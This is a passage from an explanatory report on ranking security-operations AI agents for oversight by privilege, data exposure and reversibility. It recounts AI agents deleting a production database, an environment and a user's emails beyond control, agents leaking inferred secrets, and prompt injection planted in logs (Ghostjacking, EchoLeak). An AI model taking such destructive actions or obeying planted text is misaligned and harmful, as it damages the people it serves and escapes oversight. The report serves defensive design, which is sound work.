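Agents do not reliably keep to the least powerful tool either. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks for testing this, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran eight models through these tasks, with each ordinary tool failing on its first call. Labelling the tools with their privilege reduced premature use of the powerful ones by up to 19.3 percentage points,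 or half. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege helped further. In the best case, the share of tasks a model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Labels take little effort to add and are worth adding, but even the best combination did not produce a safe completion in about half of the tasks, so labels cannot replace limits on the agent's credentials.

### What task-scoped, short-lived credentials change

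A task-scoped credential permits only what one task needs, and a short-lived one expires soon afterwards. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) extend least privilege by recommending that an agent's permissions follow its current task and that any increase need explicit authorisation.

OpenAI describes an arrangement in which each task gets a token tied to the agent and to the person or system that started the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each for a particular resource and action. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and raising its permissions only for the duration of a workflow. The firewall agent, for example, could have read-only access between tasks and, when a ticket calls for a new rule, be allowed to add one on a single firewall within ten minutes. Instructions hidden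 in that ticket could still cause the agent to add a bad rule to that firewall, but it could not delete rules on the others.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much limiting agents' permissions reduces exposure, using tasks from a fictional company. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of 15. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced exposure by 27.9%, with dangerous permissions counting for more. Noyan also trained a small language model on 500 tasks to predict the necessary permissions from a task's description. Adding this model raised the reduction to 84.4% on 100 other tasks.

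In the same test, 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, although Noyan had decided in advance that this figure should be below 10% for deployment. The exposure figure also counts these wrongly removed permissions as gains. An attacker who can influence the task description can get the model to grant too many permissions, which is a serious weakness in a SOC where tasks begin with tickets and alerts.

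Expiry limits how long an agent holds a permission, but a single call was enough to delete the PocketOS database. An agent can also retain what it has read after its access expires. The elastic scheme that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose addresses this by keeping a history of each session. An agent that has read both untrusted text and private data cannot gain permission to publish anything in that session, even after its access to the data has expired. Like any system that issues credentials, the scheme can control only the credentials that pass through it. A forgotten token in a file remains as dangerous as before, so the team still has to trace credentials.

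Temporary permissions also affect the ranking, because they make an agent's privilege vary during the day. The firewall agent may have almost no access between tasks, but if the system automatically grants it write access whenever a ticket requires it, anyone who can write a convincing ticket can activate that access. The security manager should rank the agent by the most access it can obtain without a person's approval.

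## Changing firewalls, endpoint platforms and identity systems

Write access to security infrastructure belongs in a separate class from write access to something like a report, where an agent can damage only the report itself. An agent that can edit firewall rules can change which systems across the company may exchange traffic, including systems the agent cannot open. Write access to endpoint platforms and identity systems has similar reach.

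These systems also act on many machines at once, and they supply much of the information that staff would use to notice a mistake. An agent that turns off monitoring on a server also removes the alert that might have revealed the change. Misuse is also hard to recognise because it uses the same commands that administrators send every day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the audit logs look legitimate and detection takes longer.

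### Tier 0 and the control plane

Companies had this problem with human administrators long before they had AI agents. Many companies keep their user accounts in Microsoft's Active Directory, and anyone who controls its servers, called domain controllers, can take over any of those accounts. Microsoft therefore advised customers to sort administrators into three tiers: Tier 0 for the identity system, Tier 1 for other servers and applications, and Tier 2 for ordinary workstations. Under its *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*, a Tier 0 administrator cannot sign in to a Tier 1 server or a Tier 2 workstation, because signing in can leave credentials on the machine, and an attacker who had taken over that machine could steal them.

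Microsoft has since replaced the tiers with an "enterprise access model", which sorts systems into planes. The data and workload plane holds the company's applications and data. The management plane holds the tools that IT staff use to deploy and configure them, and the control plane controls who may access what. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* says organisations should stop anyone from using a lower plane to gain control of a higher one. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* puts identity systems, central access enforcement and network controls in the control plane, and lists AI agents among the users whose access the model has to cover.

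An endpoint platform often belongs above the management plane, even though it looks like part of it. *What is Tier Zero* (Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler, 2023) explains that most such platforms let their operators run commands on any computer with the platform's software installed. If a domain controller is one of those computers, anyone who can operate the platform can control the domain controller and, through it, the company's accounts.

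As a general rule, anything that can control a top-tier system is itself top-tier. This follows from the "clean source principle", which requires everything a system's security depends on to be as secure as the system itself. If A controls B and B controls C, then A also controls C. In its guidance on GitHub, the security company SpecterOps treats any path to a Tier 0 asset as a critical finding, however many steps it takes.

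Where the top tier should end is less clear. Knudsen and colleagues count any relationship that can contribute to compromising a system or affect whether it works, so they include a Windows group called Cryptographic Operators, although they know of no way to take over the network by joining it. This caution makes sense for deciding which accounts to lock down, but it is too broad for deciding where to send scarce reviewers, because nearly every agent in a SOC contributes something to the security of the identity system. A more useful test for ranking is whether the agent's own permissions are enough to take over a top-tier system or stop it working.

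### Which agents belong in the top tier

In the invented fleet, the access approver meets this test if it can grant administrator roles. The firewall agent meets it because firewall rules are part of the control plane. The log summariser does not meet it as long as the security manager has removed its forgotten administrator role and revoked the old tokens.

The endpoint responder can only isolate computers, so it cannot take over a domain controller. But if the 10,000 computers it can isolate include the domain controllers, it can stop people across the company from signing in, which puts it in the top tier. Excluding those few servers would take it out of that tier, although it could still disrupt people's work by isolating their computers.

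The rule also covers whatever controls the agent. If the firewall agent is top-tier, so are the server it runs on, the system that stores its credential and the people who can edit its instructions. Otherwise, a company could guard its firewall administrators closely and still let any developer change the firewall by rewriting the agent's instructions.

Taken literally, the rule covers more people for agents than for ordinary software. The firewall agent acts on the text of tickets, so anyone who can open a ticket has some influence over a top-tier system and would count as a Tier 0 administrator. Treating every employee that way is unreasonable, so the company needs a check between the ticket and the firewall that the ticket's text cannot alter, such as a fixed limit on which firewall rules the agent may add.

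### The least and most dangerous changes

Permissions within one system vary a great deal. These are examples of the least and most dangerous changes an agent might make in each:

| System | Least dangerous | Most dangerous | Who would notice the most dangerous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Block one outside address for an hour | Allow all outside traffic into the internal network | Perhaps nobody until the next rule review |
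| Endpoint platform | Start a malware scan on one laptop | Wipe every computer, or run a hidden script on all of them | Everyone after a wipe, perhaps nobody after a script |
| Identity system | Sign one user out | Make an attacker's account a permanent administrator | Whoever next checks the list of administrators |
| Log store | Save a search | Delete records or stop collecting them | An investigator who later needs them |

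People notice quickly when a firewall blocks something they need, because their work stops. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes an agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that investigates such faults and proposes fixes for a person to review. One of Amazon's three examples is a list of banned domains. A firewall rule that allows too much doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so people are less likely to notice it, even if an intruder is taking advantage of it.

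Endpoint platforms have a similar weakness. A mass wipe is obvious, but an exclusion, which exempts a file or folder from detection, makes no visible difference to the user. An attacker's program in an excluded folder may raise no alert, and the analysts who should spot it rely on the console whose settings the agent changed.

Excess permissions in an identity system also don't prevent anyone from working. In March 2026, a Meta employee followed inaccurate technical advice that an in-house AI agent had posted on a forum. For almost two hours, engineers could access company and user data they weren't approved to see, according to Futurism. Meta says nobody mishandled user data and the agent itself changed nothing. An agent with write access to permissions could have made the same error without an employee acting on its advice.

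Lockouts are easier to notice, but they can shut out the people who would fix them. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports on an engineer who locked the company's administrators out of its network in 2023 and demanded $750,000. According to records, the engineer also planned to target thousands of computers. This was a deliberate attack by a person, but an AI agent that can remove administrators could cause the same kind of lockout by mistake.

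Deleting records from a log store breaks nothing immediately, but it makes it harder to work out later what happened. A SIEM can raise an alert when a source stops sending logs, but an agent with enough write access could switch off that alert too. A second copy of the logs that no agent can change is a better safeguard.

### When the management platform did the damage

The largest accident of this kind happened on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection settings to Windows computers running its endpoint software. No AI agent or attacker was involved. The file called for 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, so the software read memory outside the permitted range and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

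By then, Microsoft estimated, the file had affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, often before they could download the corrected file, so staff had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike's faulty update was routine, and the people who sent it were authorised to do so. It passed CrowdStrike's automated checks because the checking software also had a bug. An agent that can push settings to every computer could make the same sort of mistake just as fast. CrowdStrike responded by releasing such updates in stages, and a company can require its agents to do the same.

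On 11 March 2026, attackers used a management platform to deliberately damage Stryker, an American medical technology company. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) say that the attack disrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Some surgeries that used personalised implants were also rescheduled because of shipping delays.

The attackers reportedly worked through Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage and remotely reset laptops and phones. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft's identity system. TechTarget's *CIOs must now model war as an enterprise risk* gives an estimate of 80,000 devices reset across 79 countries within hours,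 and says that "every command was a legitimate administrative function". The attackers claimed more than 200,000 devices.

Official accounts support the outline but not every detail. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) warned American organisations about the misuse of legitimate endpoint management software, citing Stryker as the basis. Early reports that the attackers used no malware were wrong. Stryker said in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, and that the disruption went beyond its Microsoft systems.

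Recovery took weeks. MassDevice reports that Stryker said on 9 April its manufacturing network was fully operational. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attack had a material effect on first-quarter earnings. An analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive put organic sales about $317 million below expectations, though the attack may not explain the whole gap. Stryker kept its full-year forecast.

CISA's advice after the attack is a useful guide to which permissions matter most. It recommends that a second administrator approve sensitive changes, including device wipes, scripts and changes to administrative roles. Role changes belong on the list because an attacker who can create administrators may also be able to create the second approver. An agent that can create administrators therefore deserves as much oversight as one that can wipe devices.

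### When agents changed live systems

Agents have also broken production systems. PC Gamer's *The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention* summarises Financial Times reporting that AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without oversight. The newspaper's sources say the agent decided in December 2025 to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

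Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, not AI. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected and the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region of mainland China. Both explanations could be true, since the agent may well have chosen a destructive step that the permissions would have allowed. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would help whichever explanation is right.

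In April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, so only a limit set beforehand could have prevented the deletion.

Attackers also use their own agents. *Storm-3168*, by Microsoft researchers Weizman and Mudi (2026), describes agent-driven attacks on Microsoft's cloud that used compromised service principals, the identities under which programs sign in. The attackers explored their victims' cloud systems, deleted resources and obtained credentials. An attacker with such a credential doesn't need to trick the company's own agent, so a top-tier agent's credentials need as much protection as the agent itself.

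None of these agents was managing a firewall, an endpoint platform or an identity system for a SOC, so the cases are only indirect evidence about SOC agents. Published research adds little to that evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on agents that help run networks and IT systems. It found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. A company therefore cannot rely on published tests to show that letting an agent edit its firewalls is safe.

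### An agent that can only add blocks

If the company restricts its firewall agent to adding blocks, the agent can no longer open the network to an intruder, even if someone manipulates it. But it could still block legitimate traffic. For example, it might see hundreds of connections a minute to an unfamiliar outside address, conclude that malware is sending out data, and block the address. If the address belonged to the company's payment provider, the online shop would stop taking cards.

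The agent read the traffic correctly but had no information about what the address was for. Bansal told SC Media that even a sound fix often has to wait while engineers work out what depends on the system. Staff would notice failed payments within minutes, although they might suspect the payment software before the firewall. An attacker could also cause the block by making the provider's traffic look hostile.

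Other blocks could do more damage. If the agent blocks traffic to the log store, the SOC can no longer monitor the network. If it blocks the domain controllers, people cannot sign in. If it blocks the firewall's own management address, staff may be unable to remove the rule remotely.

The company should keep a list of addresses that the agent cannot block, and limit how many addresses one rule may cover. The firewall or the connector has to enforce both limits. With these limits, an agent that can only add blocks ranks below one that can also allow traffic. Without them, it belongs in the top tier because it can stop the identity system from working.

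### A patching agent that also tidies logs

In the six agencies' scenario, an insider asks a patching agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. Even without the log deletion, the agent's patching access may put it in the top tier. A program that can install patches can usually install other software too, so an agent that patches domain controllers can control them.

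Well-intentioned patches can also do harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that IT teams have been rushing to fix security flaws that AI uncovered, and that some of the patches have caused system failures.

The two permissions are more dangerous together because an agent that can change every computer and delete logs can remove the traces of its own mistakes, or of an intruder who has manipulated it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

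A patching agent does not need to delete logs, because the log store can remove old records on a fixed schedule. If the firewall has already sent copies to the SIEM and the agent cannot change them, the insider's request destroys much less evidence. The company still has to make the agent check who is asking, because the insider had no authority to order the patch either.

### An agent that only grants access

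The access approver changes only permissions, but it fits SpecterOps's description of control-plane assets as those that control who has access and how access is granted. If it can make somebody a firewall administrator, anyone who manipulates it can do whatever the firewall agent can do, and probably more. Ranking agents by the number of machines they touch would put it last despite this risk.

The approver's grants are temporary, but an attacker who becomes an identity administrator for ten minutes can create a second administrator account that remains after the grant expires. The six agencies also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. That rule is worth enforcing, but it would not stop the approver from granting rights to another agent or to an attacker's account.

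An agent that approves access should be ranked by the most powerful role it can grant to anyone. TrustedSec's *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID* sorts the roles in Microsoft's identity system into three tiers. The top tier contains roles that administer and secure the identity system itself, the middle tier contains roles that administer major cloud services, and the bottom tier contains limited or read-only roles. An agent that can grant only bottom-tier roles might let someone see data they should not, but it could not give anyone control of the identity system.

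If the approver can grant even one top-tier role, it should rank above the firewall agent. The firewall agent can open a path to the identity system, but an intruder would still have to sign in. The approver can give the intruder's account the rights it needs. Before ranking the approver lower, the security manager should also check which groups it can add people to, because a group with a harmless name may carry an administrator role.

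## What read-only access does and does not limit

Once the log summariser has lost its forgotten administrator role, it can do much less than the other three agents in the invented fleet, so a ranking based only on what agents can change would put it last. Some read-only agents belong last, but others see enough sensitive data, or have enough influence over what staff do next, to rank higher.

### The case for a low rank

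A mistaken search changes no firewall rule, account or computer, so staff have nothing to repair. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations center, where the researchers built an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the report an analyst files when closing the ticket. All of the agent's tools are read-only, so in their view a run that goes wrong results in "a wasted investigation".

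Read-only access also limits what an attacker gains by manipulating an agent. In August 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated Ghostjacking, in which text planted in security logs led an agent to hand over control of a company's web domain. The attack worked nine times out of ten against the coding agent Claude Code, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. It depended on the agent's permission to change the domain's settings, so an agent that could only read the logs might have been misled by the planted text but could not have handed over the domain.

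Most other harm from a read-only agent happens only if somebody acts on its output, and people may notice the problem first. This is a strong reason to rank such agents below those that can change firewalls or grant access, but a weaker one when the reading itself causes harm.

### Secrets and personal data in logs

Logs often contain things nobody meant to record. For example, people sometimes type their password into the username box, and the system may log it as a failed sign-in. Badly written programs save access tokens in their logs. If an agent finds a working credential and has any way to use it, its effective privilege grows.

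Even clean logs show which computers a company has, what protects them and which websites its staff visit, and an investigation can attach names to this data. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built starts with a suspicious outside address, finds the internal device that contacted it, and looks up the device's registered owner. Human analysts do the same, but the result still links a named student or employee to suspicious traffic.

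The university ran its models on its own hardware to keep such details inside its network. OpenAI notes that when an agent uses a hosted model, the material the agent retrieves may go to the model's provider. Staff can also send the same material themselves, without an agent. One practitioner quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) gave a language model a device's documentation and then a log file to process.

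Staff can release a wrongly isolated laptop and replace a leaked password, but they cannot undo the disclosure of an employee's browsing history. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls what the agent sends that way, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another route.

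The log summariser could disclose data even without an attacker. It reads logs that perhaps a dozen people can open and writes summaries into tickets that hundreds may be able to read. If it quotes a log entry containing a password, everyone with access to the ticket can see it. The summariser has read-only access to the logs, but like any useful agent, it has to put its output somewhere.

### Harmless records that add up

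An agent can also reveal information that no single record contains. Suppose sign-in logs show the finance director and two company lawyers working late from the same hotel, and firewall logs show all three connecting to an investment bank's document service. Neither log contains any mention of a takeover, but an agent that reads both could infer one and include it in a summary of unusual activity.

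A red-team exercise, in which testers look for ways a system could cause harm, produced a similar result. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026), a contributor's article in the trade publication CIO, describes an internal IT-support agent that could read tickets, policy documents and a staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. The agent started from a routine request for access and within two hours had pieced together information about a reorganisation that nobody involved had clearance to discuss, even though every permission was correct and every tool call was within policy.

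The article argues that companies used to get some protection from human hesitation. An analyst might stop before running a dozen sensitive searches in a row, while an agent keeps going. This is plausible, although curious employees also piece together sensitive information. One practitioner describes the exercise without naming the company or publishing a method, so the account shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

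*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same problem on 1,000 invented tasks. In one illustration, an assistant prepares an expense report from a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. It finds a lunch with a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses, then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for a new job.

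Six models completed 98% of the tasks on average but disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Adding cautionary instructions raised a combined score for finishing the task and keeping the secret by only about 3.4 points out of 100, which suggests that telling an agent to be discreet is a weak safeguard. The team built every task so that the necessary records pointed to a secret, so the leakage rate is weak evidence about ordinary work.

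*AI Agent Posture Management* (Patel, 2026) recommends classifying agents partly by how sensitive their data is and how many systems it comes from. For read-only agents, these are better measures than the number of permissions. An agent that reads one firewall's traffic counts can infer much less than one that reads every log in the company.

### Reports that people rely on

Read-only agents also affect what analysts decide. Banstola and colleagues compared their agent's drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts used some or all of the agent's text in 91% of the reports but accepted its verdict in only 67%. In one case the agent wrongly reported that a malware sample was on a computer, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

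These analysts did not follow the agent blindly, but on 26 tickets they removed uncertainty that the agent had stated. They often had good reason, because they knew the activity was normal on a university network. However, a colleague who reads the closed ticket later sees a firm conclusion and may not know there was any doubt. The SOC's managers had also let only more experienced staff use the agent, and newer analysts might overrule it less often.

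Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, because an analyst who never learns of an attack has no reason to open the original log. Banstola and colleagues cite research by Kramer and colleagues on 50 real incidents, which found that summaries written without human help often left out critical details.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often agents dismiss real attacks. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could only search for records and decide whether to dismiss each alert or send it to an analyst. All used GPT-4.1, organised in five common ways. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

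One cause was that agents treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. ReAct, a design in which each result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong computer. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

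The 40.4% figure needs careful interpretation. All but five of the attack alerts came from someone probing a website for hidden pages and weaknesses, so the agents mostly missed early scouting rather than break-ins. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now.

However, the way the agents worked greatly affected how many attacks they missed. Using the same model, Tsegai and colleagues built a version in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and another requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This version missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the original designs, so the SOC's analysts have to spend more time reviewing alerts.

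Before giving a low rank to an agent that dismisses alerts, a security manager should find out what share of known attacks it misses.

### Why security logs are untrusted input

Attackers can also cause omissions deliberately, because they control some of the text in the logs. Besides user names, they can choose text that a web server records, such as the address they request and the browser name they send, without needing an account.

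An agent can read an attacker's text even when the firewall blocks the attacker. In one of Tenet's Ghostjacking demonstrations, the firewall stopped every malicious request but logged each one word for word, and the agent later read the log. Tenet sells protection against this kind of attack, but its point about exposure applies to any SOC that logs what it blocks, even if the agent has no internet connection.

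In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how planted text affects a model with no tools. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, artificial logs and asked it to label events, summarise them or recommend a response. Without defences, the manipulation succeeded in 38% of summaries and 21% of responses for each of the other two tasks, averaged over four kinds of planted text. The strongest defence reduced the figure for summaries to 16%.

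The most effective kind of text succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, without explicitly labelling it as benign. A filter for attacks labelled "benign" would miss nearly all of these summaries.

Newer models may resist these particular texts better, and Pandey and Bhujang treat their results as a snapshot of one model. The ordering of the tasks is still a reason for caution about log summarisers. A model writing a summary can choose what to mention, and it is hard to check that choice.

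### Sensitive data, untrusted text and a way out

Planted text can also make an agent steal data, but only if the agent can access data worth stealing and has a way to send it out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The post lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, and vendors quickly fixed most of the vulnerabilities.

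In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule and credited Willison. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes the state of a system or communicates externally.

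An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also includes making changes. The firewall agent therefore has all three even if it cannot send messages outside, since it reads tickets from many people and can rewrite firewall rules. A read-only agent has the third property only if it can communicate externally, so its outward connections are the main thing to check.

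An agent without a "send" tool may still have a way to send data, which is easy to overlook. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that could read a user's email and files but could not send email by itself. An outsider could use a single email to make it leak internal data, without the user clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the details became public. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

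Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an outward connection, and even a link that a user might click. For a SOC agent, the most common outward connection is probably a lookup. The university's agent checks with outside services whether an address has a bad reputation, and it can also search the web. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) shows that somebody who observes an agent's searches over time can combine them to reconstruct private information, even if each search looks innocent. An address lookup reveals little because it accepts only an internet address, but a free-text web search can contain anything the agent has read.

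For an agent that reads security logs, the outward connection is the easiest of the three properties to remove. The agent has to read text from attackers to do its job. Removing passwords and names from logs helps, but an investigator may need the names, and some secrets will remain. Blocking outbound traffic limits the agent's work relatively little, and SOC staff can allow specific lookups as needed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet also recommends denying agents outbound network access by default and says that this alone would stop the data leak in its demonstrations.

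Meta's rule tests only for the worst results of prompt injection. Meta excludes agents' ordinary mistakes and misinformation in their responses. An agent could satisfy the rule and still dismiss 40% of attacks, so the ranking must also reflect how much people rely on the agent's reports.

### Which read-only agents can rank low

An agent deserves a low rank if its credentials really do prevent changes and its situation mostly matches the middle column:

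| Question | Supports a low rank | Supports a higher rank |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | One system, with few secrets or names | Many systems, or logs containing credentials and personal data |
| Who writes the text it reads? | The organisation's own staff and software | Outsiders, including attackers |
| Who can receive its output? | Analysts who may already read the same data | A wider group of staff, or outside services |
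| What happens to its conclusions? | An analyst compares them with the original records | Alerts close, or people and other agents act, without such a check |

The answers matter most in combination. Untrusted text alone should not move an agent far up the list, since nearly every agent in a SOC reads some. If the agent also has sensitive data and a way to send it out, it should rank above other read-only agents until somebody removes one of the three. An agent should also move up if nobody checks the alerts it dismisses, even if it has no outward connection.

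The log summariser does badly on the first two questions because it reads every security log. Its tickets also reach people who cannot open the logs, and the firewall agent acts on some of them. The summariser should still rank below the firewall agent and the access approver, which can open the network or hand over control of it directly. But if the endpoint responder cannot isolate the domain controllers, the summariser should probably rank above it, because staff can reconnect an ordinary laptop in minutes but cannot undo a log leak.

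The security manager could lower the summariser's rank while keeping its access to the logs. A filter could remove anything that looks like a credential from its summaries before they go into tickets that only the SOC can open. Each summary could link to the original records, and an analyst could regularly check a sample of the events the summariser left out. The firewall agent could accept the summariser's tickets only after a person approves them.

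## Blast radius and reversibility

A filter on the log summariser's tickets reduces the harm the agent can do without changing its permissions. Two agents with the same permissions may therefore need different amounts of oversight, depending on what the controls still let them do and how easily staff can undo it.

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the organisation enforces its security controls. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is necessary.

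Suppose the security manager enforces one control on each agent in the invented fleet:

| Agent and control | Reachable surface | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log summariser: only SOC staff can open its tickets | All security logs, ticketing | Disclosure within the SOC, and bad decisions based on its summaries | A false or revealing ticket |
| Endpoint responder: stops after 20 isolations until a person lets it continue | 10,000 computers | Several batches of 20, if people wrongly let it continue | 20 isolated computers |
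| Firewall agent: a person approves any change that lets more traffic through | Tickets, all firewall rules | Wrong blocks, and any bad change the reviewer approves | Blocking vital traffic |
| Access approver: a person approves administrator roles | All roles | Misuse of minor roles, and any administrator role approved in error | Minor roles for the wrong accounts |

The responder's blast radius is larger than its maximum completed effect because a hurried analyst may approve a second or third batch by mistake. Estimating the blast radius therefore means guessing how careful people will be. The maximum completed effect depends only on the controls, so it is the better place to start.

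### Estimating the harm from a mistake

A team can estimate the harm an agent could cause from four quantities: how many systems one action affects, how many actions the agent takes per minute, how long staff take to notice, and how much time and money they need to undo each action.

Suppose the endpoint responder has no cap on isolations and mistakes a software update for malware. It isolates one computer a second, and staff notice after ten minutes, when it has cut off 600 computers. At five minutes each, restoring them takes 50 staff hours. If the endpoint platform allowed only 20 isolations an hour, the same mistake would cut off 20 computers and take 100 minutes to repair. Both agents have the same permission, but the capped one should rank lower for oversight.

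The difference is larger when users' lost work is counted. If ten technicians share the repairs, they need five hours to restore 600 computers, and the users lose nearly 1,600 working hours in total. With the cap, the users lose about six hours.

One action can affect many systems. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, also blocks traffic to every virtual machine on it. If the capped responder isolates 20 such servers with 30 virtual machines each, it still cuts off 620 systems. The cap should count affected systems, or the platform should exclude these servers.

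A vendor's rate limit may be too high to prevent widespread damage. Microsoft's endpoint platform API accepts up to 100 isolation requests a minute and 1,500 an hour. The uncapped responder sends 60 a minute, so only the hourly limit would slow it, and it could still isolate all 10,000 computers in under seven hours. With a cap of 20 an hour, it would need almost three weeks.

However, an hourly cap does not limit the total. If the mistake starts on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the capped responder isolates 1,200 computers, twice as many as the uncapped one did in ten minutes. A SOC that does not watch its agents at weekends also needs a limit on total isolations, after which the agent waits for a person.

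Staff may also notice a mistake and be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a director of AI alignment at Meta who watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. The agent had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. In another case, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out technicians in error while staff tried to stop it.

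OpenAI points out that revoking an agent's credential does not stop work already under way, so staff have to stop the agent as well. If doing both takes five more minutes, the uncapped responder isolates another 300 computers. The estimate should therefore use the time until staff have stopped the agent, which they can measure in a drill.

### Degrees of reversibility

The cost of undoing an action varies even between actions that look alike:

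| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a firewall rule | Enable it again | The effects of traffic that passed or failed meanwhile |
| Delete a firewall rule | Rebuild it from a backup or from memory | The same effects, and errors in the rebuilt rule |
| Isolate a computer | Release it | Lost working time |
| Wipe a computer | Reinstall it and restore its files | Loss of any files without a backup |
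| Disclose private data | Impossible | Somebody else has the data |

The agent should have permission for only the milder action when that action is enough. The firewall agent can currently delete rules, but it could disable them instead and leave deletion to a person.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A compensable action cannot be undone exactly, but a further step of known cost leads to an acceptable result.

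Disabling a firewall rule that blocks intruders can fail the last condition. The agent can re-enable the rule in a second, but an attacker who entered while it was off is still inside the network.

The classes alone are too coarse to rank SOC agents. Any change to access or availability counts as hard to recover, so isolating a laptop for five minutes falls in the same class as much more lasting damage. Labels also depend on who assigns them. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft labels with AI assistance, matched only 75, and moved most of the others to a more severe class. A team would learn more by writing down how it would undo each action and how long that would take.

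An action's name can also be misleading. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores how easily staff can undo common repairs, based on 30 hand-labelled recoveries. Rolling back a configuration scores 0.90 out of 1, but a restart, which sounds routine, scores 0.10.

Undoing an agent's mistake can erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit every time. A firewall team that restores last night's backup could likewise lose a rule that an analyst added this morning to stop an attack. The team should restore only the rules that the agent changed.

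Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million tool calls by agents built on its Claude models and classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the share in a SOC may be quite different. Even at 0.8%, a fleet that takes 5,000 actions a day would take 40 irreversible ones.

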